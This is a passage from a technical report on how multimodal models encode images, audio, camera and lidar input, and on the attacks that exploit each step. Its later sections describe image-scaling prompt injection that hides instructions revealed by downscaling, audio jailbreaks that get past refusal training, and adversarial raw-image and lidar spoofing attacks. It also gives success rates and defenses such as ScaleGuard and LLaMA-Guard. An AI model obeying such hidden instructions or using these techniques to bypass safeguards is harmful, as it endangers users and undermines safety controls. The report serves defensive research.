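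According to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-4o and some other older models instead divide an image into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. At the default setting, the service shrinks the phone photo to fit a 2,048-pixel square, then shrinks it again until the shorter side is 768 pixels. The result, 1,024 by 768 pixels, takes four tiles. Newer OpenAI models keep most images at full size by default.

Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, worked out how the same photo reaches several current models:

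| Model | Setting | Size the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | default | 2,212 × 1,659 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | default | about 2,300 pixels on the long side (estimate) |
| GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol | default | 4,000 × 3,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol | high | 1,824 × 1,368 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | host's default | 4,000 × 3,008 |

Claude receives about 31% as many pixels as the original has, and no later step can restore the lost detail.

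The model next cuts the image into patches, often 14 or 16 pixels on a side. Cutting discards nothing, but it can split a small letter between patches. The model then turns each patch into an embedding. A 14-pixel patch has 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 color values, so an embedding with fewer numbers generally loses some of that information.

Each embedding also needs information about the patch's position, because without it attention could not distinguish a photo from the same patches in scrambled order. *Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that positions can become blurred if a developer trains a model on small images and then stretches its position values to cover larger ones.

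Many models compress the image once more before the language model receives it, which can also lose detail. Qwen3-VL, for example, cuts a 512-by-512 image into 1,024 patches and merges each two-by-two group into one visual token, leaving 256.

### Smaller patches, higher accuracy

A 2025 study by Wang and colleagues described patches as lossy compression. To measure how much large patches hurt performance, they trained image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of photos in 1,000 categories, using patches from 16 pixels on a side down to a single pixel. For images of the usual size, 224 by 224 pixels, they used a model called Adventurer, whose computation grows in proportion to the number of patches. The table compares its training time with that of a standard Vision Transformer, in hours per pass through the training images on one A100 processor.

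| Patch side (pixels) | Patches per image | Accuracy (Adventurer) | Hours, Adventurer | Hours, Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 196 | 82.6% | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 784 | 83.9% | 1.76 | 1.86 |
| 4 | 3,136 | 84.3% | 6.86 | 9.79 |
| 2 | 12,544 | 84.5% | 27.45 | 80.06 |
| 1 | 50,176 | 84.6% | 115.08 | 967.99 |

Each halving of the patch side raised accuracy, but the first provided 1.3 of the 2.0 points gained, and the last provided 0.1 while quadrupling the compute.

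Each halving of the patch width produces four times as many patches, and Adventurer's training time also rises about fourfold. In a Vision Transformer, each halving means 16 times as many comparisons between patches. The comparisons are a small part of the computation with 196 patches but most of it with 50,176, which is why the last halving multiplied the training time by 12. Memory use rose from 62 megabytes per image to about 16 gigabytes. Training a Vision Transformer on single pixels at this image size for the 300 passes that Wang and colleagues used would take about 290,000 hours, compared with about 50,000 for all the experiments in their paper.

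Patch size mattered much more for very small images. A 64-by-64-pixel image divides into only 16 patches when each is 16 pixels wide, and shrinking the patches to single pixels raised a Vision Transformer's score from 68.2% to 81.3%. Smaller patches could also make up for a smaller model. On 128-pixel images, the smallest Adventurer model with 4-pixel patches scored 80.4%, while the largest with 16-pixel patches scored 79.8%.

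A longer sequence also gives a model more computation, which alone could explain the gains. To check, Wang and colleagues kept the 16-pixel patches and lengthened the sequence by interpolating between the patch embeddings, which adds no new detail. At a length of 12,544, this raised accuracy by 0.2 points, while using the same number of smaller patches raised it by 1.9 points. Most of the gain therefore comes from the smaller patches.

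Wang and colleagues conclude that large patches lose information. But the embeddings in the Vision Transformer they tested are long enough to hold a whole 16-by-16-pixel patch, so smaller patches may help mainly because they let later layers compare fine details directly.

Shrinking the image hurt performance even when the number of patches stayed the same. With 784 patches each, a 448-pixel image with 16-pixel patches scored 0.4 points higher than a 224-pixel image with 8-pixel patches. The average ImageNet photo is about 490 by 430 pixels, and enlarging images beyond their original size brought no further gain.

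Cutting a whole image into small patches wastes computation on areas with little detail, such as empty sky. *Accelerating Vision Transformers with Adaptive Patch Sizes* (Choudhury, Kim et al., 2025) uses large patches for smooth areas and small ones for detailed areas, much as BPE gives common strings long tokens. The method measures detail by the entropy of the pixel values in a patch, which is 0 for a single color. It starts with the largest patches, keeps any whose entropy is below a threshold, and divides the rest. The largest model tested processed 50% more images per second with this method, and its accuracy was 88.4% instead of 88.5%.

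### Patterns that line up with the patches

Patch boundaries can also hide an edge that is obvious to a person. Suppose a model uses 14-pixel patches and an image shows a six-by-six grid of colored squares with no lines between them. The top-left square is red and the one to its right is blue.

| | Squares 28 pixels wide | Squares 30 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | pixels 1–28 | pixels 1–30 |
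| Second patch (pixels 15–28) | all red | all red |
| Third patch (pixels 29–42) | all blue | 2 columns red, 12 columns blue |
| Edge between red and blue | between two patches | inside the third patch |

With 28-pixel squares, every edge in the grid falls between patches. Each square fills exactly four patches, and each of the image's 144 patches contains a single color. With 30-pixel squares, all five vertical and all five horizontal edges between squares fall inside patches. The patches they cross contain two colors, so the edge is part of their embeddings.

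Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Steal the Patch Size*, found that this affects counting. They showed models six-by-six grids in eight possible colors and asked for the size of the grid. They tried a range of square sizes, with 1,200 images at each size. Accuracy fell sharply at regular intervals:

| Model | Square sizes where accuracy fell (pixels) | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 and Claude 4.5 | 28, 42, 56, 70, 84 | 14 |
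| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | about 42, 56, 70, 84, 98 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 32, 48, 64, 80 | 16 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 48, 64, 80 | 16 |

GPT-4.1-mini's mean accuracy at sizes that were multiples of 16 was about five standard errors below its mean at other sizes, a drop that would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0001). Grids of five by five and seven by seven gave the same pattern. GPT-4o had no regular drops at first, apparently because its service resizes every image to a fixed size, which changes where the edges fall. Regular drops appeared when the researchers placed the grids on a canvas of constant size.

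The intervals match the published patch sizes of the two Qwen models. They are also half the width of the squares that Anthropic and OpenAI use to count visual tokens (28 and 32 pixels), which would make sense if those companies' models merge patches in groups of four, as Qwen3-VL does. These matches are good evidence that the patch grid causes the drops, although the tested models are older than the leading ones of late 2026.

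Hu and colleagues compare the failure to miscounting the letters in "strawberry". The comparison is apt because the encoding preserves the information in both cases. A red patch next to a blue one still implies an edge between them, but the model has to compare the patches to find it.

Aligning an image's contents with the patches can also help. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe, a small network, to recover the color of every cell in a grid from the output of a model's vision encoder (the part that turns patches into embeddings). Accuracy tended to peak at sizes where the cells lined up with the patches, and cells that crossed a patch boundary were harder to recover than those inside one patch. The two results are compatible because counting depends on edges, which are easy to notice when a patch contains two colors, while a color is easy to identify when it fills the whole patch.

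The same study shows that much of the difficulty with grids arises after the encoding. Zhang and colleagues asked models to transcribe grids of three colors as numbers. GPT-5-mini transcribed 97.3% of 6×6 grids without error, but none of the 9×9 grids. Gemini-3-Flash got 69.7% of 12×12 grids entirely right, but no 20×20 grids. Qwen3-VL-8B named the right color for only 35% of cells in 12×12 grids, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. Yet the probe recovered every cell of 32×32 grids from the same model's encoder.

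The comparison favors the probe because it was trained on this task and the models were not. Still, it shows that the encoder's output contained the colors. The open models also made more errors as they wrote out the grid from left to right and top to bottom, which suggests that they lost track of their position in it.

### Fine visual tasks in 2026

Levental (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, asked three leading models to transcribe grids in which some cells were filled. ChatGPT 5.2 reported 112 to 133 filled cells in grids that had 78 to 94, Claude Opus reported too few, and Gemini 3 often produced crosses and L-shapes that were not in the image. All three did better when text symbols, rather than filled squares, marked the cells. The symbols also reach the model through patches, so patches alone can't explain the gap. Models may have had much more practice reading text.

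Newer models have improved, but unevenly. In September, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, compared six frontier systems with people and with specialist vision models. GPT-6 Astra led on all the tasks in this table:

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Other five systems | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | 93.8–97.5 | 98.0 (people) |
| 2D spatial reasoning | 96.0 | 79.3–89.1 | 95.8 (people) |
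| Telling similar things apart | 86.1 | 64.0–77.0 | 96.5 (people) |
| Counting objects | 82.7 | 69.6–80.3 | 94.0 (people) |
| Locating objects in satellite images | 26.4 | 11.2–20.2 | 75.5 (specialist model) |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 14.1–23.1 | 82.0 (people) |

Astra reads text and reasons about flat layouts as well as people do, but it scores more than ten points lower at counting and telling similar things apart. OpenAI's documentation still lists small text, counting and precise location among its models' weaknesses.

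These scores can't show how much of each gap comes from the encoding, because Rasheed and colleagues did not vary the patch size or resolution. The scores also depend on expertise. In pathology images, for example, the systems could often locate a cell nucleus but not identify its type.

### What shrinking removes

To isolate the effect of image size, Vohra and Xu printed random five-character codes at ten text sizes on plain gray images. They measured how tall the capital letters had to be for a model to read half of the codes exactly. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, this height was 4.2 pixels on an image 1,024 pixels wide and 12.0 pixels on one 8,000 pixels wide. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, it rose from 4.2 to 13.2 pixels between the same two widths.

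Claude's older and current size limits can be used to test whether shrinking causes the loss. On the largest image, the current limits keep 1.74 times as many pixels per side as the older ones, so if shrinking is the cause, text should need to be 1.74 times as tall under the older limits. The measured ratios were 1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet. On an image half as wide, both ratios were about 1.55, so the explanation fits less well there.

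Real photos have more clues than printed codes. Vohra and Xu asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small objects in large photos and compared three ways of sending each photo. The first sent the whole photo. The second sent a small overview along with four or nine tiles cut from the original. In the third, a two-step zoom, the model first named the region it needed and then received it at higher resolution.

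| Model | Whole photo | Tiles | Two-step zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2% | 73.7% | 73.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4% | 83.5% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 58.6% | 70.5% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1% | 80.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 38.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7% | 83.7% | 82.2% |

OpenAI's low scores for whole photos come mostly from rejected images. Its default setting rejects any image that needs more than 30,000 patches, which ruled out 215 of the 601 questions. Sol scored 79.0% on the rest. The two-step zoom used about 40% as many image tokens as the tiles did.

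Avoiding the shrinking step explains only part of the improvement from tiles. For about half of the questions, Claude had received the photo at full size, and tiles still added 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet. When Claude's service had shrunk the photo, tiles added 16.8 points for Haiku and 17.2 for Sonnet. Tiles may help with full-size photos because a small object fills more of a tile than of the whole photo.

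A missing detail does the most harm when the model answers confidently anyway. Vohra and Xu looked at questions that a model got wrong when shown the whole photo but right when shown tiles. About half the time, both Claude and Gemini models replied that they could not tell. But Gemini's models gave a confident wrong answer in 43% to 48% of these cases, compared with 5% to 9% for Claude's. With Claude, an application can therefore send the whole photo first and try tiles only after an unsure reply. This approach scored within 1.4 points of always using tiles and used 62% to 70% of the image tokens.

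Shrinking can also make an agent click in the wrong place. Claude gives pixel positions in the resized image. On the standard tier, a screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels becomes 1,456 by 819, so a button in the middle of the screen moves from 960 pixels from the left to 728. An agent that clicked at 728 on the real screen would miss by 232 pixels. Anthropic tells developers to resize screenshots themselves or convert the positions back.

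### What shrinking can reveal

Shrinking an image can also make a pattern appear. The grid below shows a six-by-six-pixel image with two black specks. Each dot is a white pixel and each square is a black one.

```
· · ·   · · ·
· ■ ·   · · ·
· · ·   · · ·

· · ·   · · ·
· · ·   · ■ ·
· · ·   · · ·
```

Suppose the software shrinks the image to two by two by keeping only the middle pixel of each block of nine. The result is a checkerboard:

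```
■ ·
· ■
```

Two of the original 36 pixels were black, and now half of the image is black. In a photo with millions of pixels, such specks could look like noise.

*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) traces the security research on this effect to 2019, when Xiao and colleagues made images whose content changed when standard software shrank them. These images fooled image classifiers, including commercial cloud services. Quiring and colleagues analyzed the cause in 2020. Many resizing methods compute each new pixel from a small window of old ones, so when the reduction is large, most of the original pixels have no effect on the result. Earlier work had mostly aimed to change what a classifier recognized, but in 2025 the security company Trail of Bits showed that the same weakness could be used for prompt injection, by delivering hidden instructions to AI products.

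A pattern can also emerge when the software uses every pixel. Suppose the left half of an image alternates between brightness values of 40 and 160, and the right half between 80 and 200. At full size, the difference between the halves is easy to miss because their values overlap. Shrinking the image by averaging neighboring pixels turns the left half into a flat 100 and the right half into a flat 140, with a clear edge between them.

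The images in Zhao, Ji and colleagues' *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (November 2026) seem to work mainly in this second way. The researchers hid short written instructions in textured scenes such as foliage and woven fabric. They counted an attack as successful if a model reported the text in the shrunken image but not in the 512-pixel original. They tested 300 images on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini-3-Flash.

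| Side of the shrunken image (pixels) | Reduction | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8-fold | 58.75% |
| 128 | 4-fold | 17.68% |
| 224 | 2.3-fold | 6.85% |
| 336 | 1.5-fold | 5.60% |

The effect depends heavily on extreme reduction. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would shrink a 512-pixel image under their current rules, so the attack would need an application that makes tiny thumbnails first. Services do shrink very large images, and Claude's reduces a photo 8,000 pixels wide by a factor of about 3.6, close to the fourfold case. But the result is still far more than 128 pixels on a side, so the success rate might be quite different.

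The study also doesn't establish that people would miss the text. Zhao and colleagues count text as hidden if the model fails to report it at full size, and they explicitly don't claim that it is invisible to people.

Models also don't always follow the hidden instructions they read. In a further test, two web agents visited pages containing one of the images. Gemini-3-Flash noticed the hidden instruction 67.67% of the time, but its rate of harmful actions rose only from 2.33% in the baseline condition to 4.00%. GPT-4o's rate rose from 1.67% to 3.67%. With 300 cases, these increases amount to five and six additional harmful actions, which could be due to chance.

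### Protecting the resizing step

One defense is to filter an image before shrinking it, so that every original pixel contributes to the result. In the first example above, averaging each block of nine would turn the checkerboard's two black pixels very light gray (227 on a scale where white is 255), and the hidden pattern would almost disappear. Filtering addresses the cause that Quiring and colleagues identified, and they proposed a defense designed to address that cause.

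Filtering can't be expected to stop the second kind of pattern, because averaging reveals it. Zhao and colleagues tested four kinds of filtering and compression, as well as hiding random parts of each image, on a separate set of 100 images. The attack succeeded 67% to 69% of the time with these defenses and 68% without them.

Another defense is to show users the image as the model receives it, so that anyone who looked would see a hidden instruction that appears only after shrinking. Developers can do this for Claude by resizing an image before they upload it and showing the user that copy. They can also tell the service to reject oversized images instead of shrinking them, which guards against mistakes in their own resizing. Anthropic offers these options to keep pixel positions accurate, but they also remove the difference between what the user sees and what the model receives, which a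 scaling attack relies on. This doesn't work for PDF files, because Anthropic's service converts their pages to images at sizes the developer can't control. A preview is also little help when an agent reads hundreds of web images without anyone watching.

ScaleGuard, a detector from the same study by Zhao and colleagues, automates the comparison by checking the 512-pixel image against nine smaller copies, made at three sizes with three resizing methods. It rejects the image if text appears consistently in the smaller copies but not in the 512-pixel image. The detector cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% on 70 test images and rejected none of 70 harmless ones. New attack images that the researchers developed using the detector succeeded 42.5% of the time without it and 15.0% with it.

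Running ScaleGuard on every image would take a lot of compute, because a model has to read ten versions of each one. The sample of harmless images is also small. Even if the true rate of false alarms were 4%, a sample of 70 would have about a 6% chance of producing no false alarms. Agreement across scales doesn't show whether an instruction is safe to follow. Text that is visible at every size would pass the check, so an agent still needs protection against ordinary prompt injection.

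## Processing of sound, camera and lidar signals

A camera does a lot of processing to produce an image before that image is resized. Sound and lidar scans also pass through a front end before they reach a model. All three front ends discard part of the signal, and researchers have linked each to security failures, though few experiments isolate the encoding from the rest of the system.

### From air pressure to frames

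At Whisper's rate of 16,000 air-pressure samples a second, a recording can represent frequencies only up to half that rate, or 8,000 hertz (vibrations per second). A tone of 10,000 hertz can produce exactly the same samples as a tone of 6,000, so the equipment has to filter out frequencies above 8,000 hertz before sampling at this rate. Without the filter, the higher tone could be recorded as the lower one, the same kind of error that turned two specks into a checkerboard in the shrunken image.

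The software then reduces each 25-millisecond window, which holds 400 samples, to the energy in 80 frequency bands. The result is a mel spectrogram, named after the mel scale, which spaces frequencies roughly the way people hear them. A common formula converts a frequency f in hertz to mels:

m = 2595 log₁₀(1 + f / 700)

The step from 200 to 300 hertz spans 119 mels, but the step from 5,000 to 5,100 hertz spans only 20. The bands are evenly spaced in mels, so higher bands cover wider ranges of frequencies.

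The spectrogram does not record how the sound waves lined up in time within the window, or which frequencies in a band the energy came from. Speech recognition can tolerate these losses because the bands keep most of what distinguishes one speech sound from another.

### Continuous features or discrete codes

The simplest voice assistants transcribe speech and pass the text to an ordinary language model. Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* that transcription removes tone of voice, accent and emotion, and passes any errors on to the language model. Other models take in the sound itself, either as continuous features (lists of numbers that can take any value) or as discrete codes from a fixed codebook.

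Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two options in *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features?*, using the same speech encoders and language models. Each encoder turns a second of speech into 50 lists of 1,024 numbers. In the continuous version, the software joins neighboring lists in pairs, and a small trained layer converts the pairs into embeddings for the language model.

The discrete version numbers 2,000 cluster centers and replaces each list with the number of the nearest one. It then drops consecutive repeats and applies BPE, as a text tokenizer would. For example, six lists might become the codes 17, 17, 17, 402, 402 and 9. Dropping the repeats leaves 17, 402 and 9. If 17 and 402 often occur together, BPE merges them, leaving two tokens. Dropping the repeats also discards how long each sound lasted.

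The continuous features take up 819,200 bits per second of speech, and the codes take up 650 even before the software drops repeats. Much of the difference is numerical redundancy, so the proportion of information lost is smaller than the reduction in bits. The table shows results for one of the encoders, WavLM, with Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task | Measure | Discrete codes | Continuous features |
|---|---|---|---|
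| Transcribing clear speech | word errors (lower is better) | 2.96% | 1.65% |
| Transcribing speech in noisy places | word errors | 9.13% | 5.43% |
| Identifying individual speech sounds | sound errors | 7.02% | 10.44% |
| Recognizing what the speaker wants done | accuracy | 67.0% | 85.6% |
| Recognizing emotion | accuracy | 36.1% | 65.9% |

The codes were better only at identifying speech sounds, probably because the clusters roughly correspond to such sounds. They did worst at recognizing emotion. Replacing a language model of 0.5 billion parameters with Llama raised emotion accuracy from 59.5% to 65.9% with continuous features, but with codes, accuracy fell from 38.0% to 36.1%. This would be expected if the codes had discarded the relevant information.

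Other gaps came partly from training. In recognizing what a speaker wants, extra training on transcription raised accuracy with codes from 57.0% to 66.4% in a smaller model, and with continuous features from 76.8% to 81.2%. Training with codes took only about a quarter as long as training with continuous features. These results apply to codes made by clustering. Other models use neural codecs, which are designed to let a decoder rebuild the sound and so may preserve more of the speaker's tone.

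Audio vocabularies also have rare entries. Wang and colleagues found that the least common 20% of codes made up only 5% of occurrences, and they call these codes under-trained, following Land and Bartolo. But a rare code still appears about a quarter as often as the average one, so most of these codes are far less rare than " SolidGoldMagikarp". Removing some of them during training hardly changed the number of transcription errors.

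### Harmful requests in speech

Many audio models start from a language model that has already learned to refuse harmful text. A spoken version of the same request produces different embeddings, so here too the model may understand a request that its refusal training doesn't cover. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 246 harmful requests, both as text and as computer-generated speech. An AI judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counting as compliance. The table shows the results for the ten open models.

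| Model | Audio input | Complied with text | Complied with speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT | discrete | 29.8% | 20.7% |
| Spirit LM | discrete | 56.1% | 27.2% |
| GLM-4-Voice | discrete | 18.7% | 19.5% or 26.4% |
| SALMONN | continuous | 38.2% | 38.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio | continuous | 6.9% | 7.3% |
| LLaMA-Omni | continuous | 9.6% | 58.9% |
| DiVA | continuous | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Freeze-Omni | continuous | 9.8% | 13.0% |
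| VITA-1.0 | continuous | 12.6% | 41.5% |
| VITA-1.5 | continuous | 12.6% | 14.6% |

The three discrete models complied with 20% to 27% of spoken requests, and the seven continuous models complied with 7% to 59%. The averages were close, at 22% to 25% for the discrete models and 26% for the continuous ones. The two commercial models, GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 2.0, complied with 3.3% and 5.7% of spoken requests.

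Peng and colleagues conclude that discrete codes, combined with training on mixed speech and text, are the most promising way to carry refusals over from text to speech. Their comparison can't establish this, because the models also differ in their underlying language models and safety training. LLaMA-Omni complied with 58.9% of spoken requests and DiVA with 7.7%, even though both feed continuous features from the same version of Whisper into eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. The choice between codes and features therefore can't explain that gap, which probably comes from how each developer trained the model to use speech.

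The results for the discrete models also give the argument little support. SpeechGPT and Spirit LM complied less often with speech than with text, but Peng and colleagues attribute this to the models' poor understanding of speech. The remaining model, GLM-4-Voice, complied with speech at a rate of 19.5% in one of the paper's tables and 26.4% in others. The first figure is close to its rate for text, which would fit the argument, but the second is almost eight points above the text rate.

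In LLaMA-Omni's last layer, harmful and harmless spoken requests formed a single cluster, while the text versions were clearly separate. Qwen2-Audio also uses continuous features, but its harmful and harmless spoken requests remained separate. So continuous features can preserve the distinction a model needs to refuse harmful requests, but a model may not learn to use it.

The speaker's accent and gender made little difference on average. Speaking another language lowered average compliance from 22.1% to between 6.5% (Russian) and 18.9% (Chinese), probably because many of these models understood the other languages poorly. Altering the recordings had a much larger effect. When an attacker could try up to 600 variations of each recording, with changes such as speed, pitch and background noise, and needed only one to work, average success reached 88.9%.

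A filter that reads only the model's written answer doesn't depend on how the sound was encoded. One such filter, LLaMA-Guard, reduced average compliance with unaltered spoken requests from 21.5% to 0.4%. When the average also included eight kinds of attack, compliance fell less, from 53.7% to 35.7%.

Aloufi and colleagues also criticize earlier audio benchmarks for mixing models that process sound in different ways. But both models in their experiments use continuous features, so their results can't show whether discrete codes would be safer. Finding out would require a setup like Wang and colleagues', with the same encoder, language model and refusal training for the discrete and continuous versions, followed by a test of refusals.

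### What altered audio comes to represent

An attacker with access to a model's weights can calculate small changes to a recording that make harmful output more likely. In *I am bad*, Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) optimized such recordings to make SALMONN-7B produce hateful sentences, then tested them with written requests that the model normally refused. The best recordings succeeded with up to 65% of the hateful requests they were designed for, and the model still answered nearly all of a set of simple reasoning questions correctly.

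SALMONN processes sound partly through Whisper, so the researchers used Whisper's transcriptions to see how the altered audio registered. After 500 rounds of changes to a recording of the question "What is the highest mountain in the world?", Whisper transcribed it as "Human is the hate that's mounting in the world." It transcribed an altered piece of music as first-person insults. The added sound was meaningless noise to a listener, but Whisper's features had come to resemble those of hostile speech.

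Hidden speech can't explain every success, however. When Gupta and colleagues limited the changes to make them harder to notice, the transcriptions stayed correct, yet the recordings succeeded 7% to 40% of the time. Unoptimized random noise succeeded 8% of the time. The transcription is also only indirect evidence, because SALMONN's language model receives Whisper's features, not the transcribed words. A filter that checks transcriptions for hostile language would therefore miss some of these attacks.

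Most of the tests fed the altered file directly to the model. In a physical test, the researchers played recordings through a speaker and re-recorded them with a phone. This reduced success more than any other degradation they tried, although many recordings still worked to some extent. The results come from a single open model that is now old.

### How a camera makes an image

A camera sensor measures brightness but not color, so most cameras cover it with a grid of tiny color filters. The usual pattern repeats a block of four filters, one red, one blue and two green, as Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) explain in *SoK*, a review of camera security in self-driving cars. Each pixel measures only one of the three colors, so the camera measures 12 million of the 36 million color values in a 12-megapixel photo.

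Before any color processing, each pixel's raw reading is already limited by the sensor. In simplified form, the model of this process in Zhang, Dong and Heide (2021)'s *All You Need is RAW* is

reading = offset + gain × min(capacity, light + noise) + rounding error

A pixel's capacity is the most light it can register. If the capacity is 10,000 units, a white truck that sends 12,000 units to the sensor and a bright sky that sends 30,000 both register as 10,000. The edge between them is lost, and no later step can recover it from that exposure.

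An image signal processor, usually a dedicated chip, turns the raw readings into an ordinary image. Its main steps are:

- **Demosaicing** estimates the two missing colors at each pixel from nearby pixels. A simple method sets the green value at a red pixel to the average of its four green neighbors. Suppose the red pixel lies on the dark side of an edge, where three of the neighbors read 40 and the fourth, across the edge, reads 160. The estimate is 70, although the true value is about 40, so a false color can appear along the edge.
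- **Denoising** smooths out random variation, which can also erase faint texture.
- **Color correction** adjusts for the lighting. Under warm light, a gray card might read 150 for red, 100 for green and 50 for blue. Multiplying red by two thirds and blue by two makes it gray again, but doubling the blue values also doubles their noise.
- **Tone adjustment** brightens dark areas and fits the readings into fewer levels. A 12-bit reading has 4,096 possible values, while each color in an ordinary image has 256.

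Resizing, if any, comes after these steps. The details vary between manufacturers and are often secret. Most processors are designed to produce images that look good to people, which isn't necessarily what a model needs.

### Attacks that depend on the camera

Because pipelines differ, two cameras can turn the same raw data into slightly different images. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) looked for small changes to raw images that would make an image classifier choose a wrong label with one pipeline but not with others. They tested two commercial chips and two simple software pipelines, all with the same type of classifier.

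The changes fooled the intended pipeline in 92% to 98% of cases and each of the others in less than 5%. The same kind of attack fooled the other pipelines 15% to 94% of the time when the researchers didn't try to spare them. A network that passes a security test with one camera can therefore fail it with another.

These results came from a laboratory, where the camera photographed images on a monitor. The researchers added the changes to the raw data by computer, which a real attacker could do only with access to the camera's data. A second experiment, closer to a physical attack, altered the picture on the monitor to target one of two lenses. It succeeded about 90% of the time with that lens and less than 10% with the other. Even so, a monitor in a lab is a much easier setting than a street, where light and distance change.

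In the same year, Zhang and colleagues used camera processing as a defense. Their software uses a neural network to estimate the raw data behind an image, then converts the estimate back into an ordinary image. This tends to remove small malicious changes because the network has learned to produce raw data like that of real cameras.

The defense was tested only digitally, on ImageNet photos. Under a standard attack that changes each color value by at most 4 steps out of 255, the classifier was right 66% of the time with the defense, compared with 50% with the best of six earlier methods. Under an attack designed to get around this kind of preprocessing, accuracy fell to 39%, while none of the earlier methods exceeded 7%.

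Realistic raw data seems to matter, since accuracy under the standard attack fell from 66% to 47% when Zhang and colleagues trained the software on artificial raw images. But the conversion only estimates the raw data, so it can't restore detail that the original camera lost.

The two studies are compatible. Camera processing can destroy a malicious pattern if the attacker didn't account for that processing, but an attacker who did can design a pattern that survives it or even depends on it. The drop from 66% to 39% is consistent with this.

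### Later work on raw images

Security researchers have still paid little attention to the processing between a camera's sensor and the model. Of the 42 security papers that Kühr and colleagues reviewed, only five focused on it. Most of the others dealt with objects and lights in the scene, the sensor or the model.

More recent work has mostly studied which steps a model needs for ordinary accuracy. *Spatial-Frequency Aware for Object Detection in RAW Image* (2025) cites earlier findings that demosaicing and gamma correction, a form of tone adjustment, are the two critical steps for image classification. *FreqAdapt* (2026) notes that errors can build up from one step to the next. One alternative is to train the pipeline together with the model, but the networks for this are often too large for small devices.

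Older tests usually edited finished images, but newer ones also change the camera's settings or raw data. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) adds effects such as sensor noise and blur to raw data, and *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) uses photos of the same scenes taken with 27 combinations of exposure settings.

*RawVLA* (2026) applied this approach to models that control robots. In simulated tasks, exposure affected performance most and the number of bits per reading affected it least. This makes sense because overexposure can erase an edge completely, while coarser rounding usually just blurs small differences in brightness. Training on varied images did not fully protect the models from extreme exposure. The models tolerated mild sensor noise but got worse quickly once it reached a moderate level. The test varied noise independently of light, but in a real camera noise becomes more noticeable as a scene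 gets darker, so the simulation may understate the problem at night.

### From laser pulses to cells

A lidar scanner sends out laser pulses and measures how long each takes to return. A pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has traveled 60 meters, so it hit something 30 meters away. The pulses spread out as they travel, and a distant object therefore returns far fewer points than a near one. For a flat surface of width w and height h at distance d, facing the scanner, the number of points is roughly

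N = wh / (d² × a × b)

where a and b are the horizontal and vertical angles between neighboring pulses, in radians. The table applies this to the back of a car 1.8 meters wide and 1.5 meters high, with angles of 0.2 and 0.4 degrees.

| Distance | Points from the car |
|---|---|
| 10 meters | about 1,100 |
| 20 meters | about 280 |
| 50 meters | about 44 |
| 100 meters | about 11 |

Occlusion also reduces the number of lidar points. If a truck hides 90% of the car at 10 meters, only about 110 points remain. A detector must therefore learn to recognize cars from very few points.

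Many detectors summarize the points in each cell of a grid, which can lose detail. Suppose the summary is the number of points, their average height and their maximum height. Points at 0.2, 0.4 and 1.5 meters then give the same summary as points at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5 meters, so the model can't tell them apart. Other detectors compute features directly from the individual points, which avoids this loss but usually takes more computing.

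Both kinds of detector can also miss the empty space that a scan implies. When a lidar pulse returns from a point 30 meters away, the 30 meters it crossed were empty. Neither a list of points nor a grid of cells encodes this directly, so the model has to infer it from the points' positions.

### Fake and missing objects

In a lidar spoofing attack, someone aims a laser at the scanner so that it records false points. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) tried to create a fake obstacle just ahead of a car running Apollo, Baidu's driving software. Apollo sorted the points into a grid seen from above. Its detector did not recognize an object when they added false points without a plan, but the attack succeeded about 75% of the time when they optimized the points' positions.

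*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) describes a more general weakness in lidar detectors. A detector accepts a few dozen points as a car because distant or partly hidden cars return that few. An attacker can therefore fake a car by placing the same number of points close to the scanner, where an unobstructed car would return hundreds or thousands. The attack succeeded about 80% of the time on average and did not require knowledge of the detector's internals.

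The 2020 study tested detectors that represented the scan as a grid seen from above, as upright columns or as individual points. All were vulnerable, so grouping points into cells can't be the main cause. The scan contained evidence that the car was fake, but the detectors didn't use it. A check for impossible patterns, such as pulses passing through a supposedly solid car, reduced the attack's average success rate to 5.5%. A new detector that also used a view from the scanner's position reduced it to about 2.3%.

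Both studies measured the detectors' mistakes by adding false points to recorded scans, and the 2019 study tested the effects on driving in a simulator. Neither showed that an attacker could keep a laser aimed at the scanner of a moving car. Many newer scanners vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognizable pattern, which makes it much harder for an attacker to put false points in chosen places.

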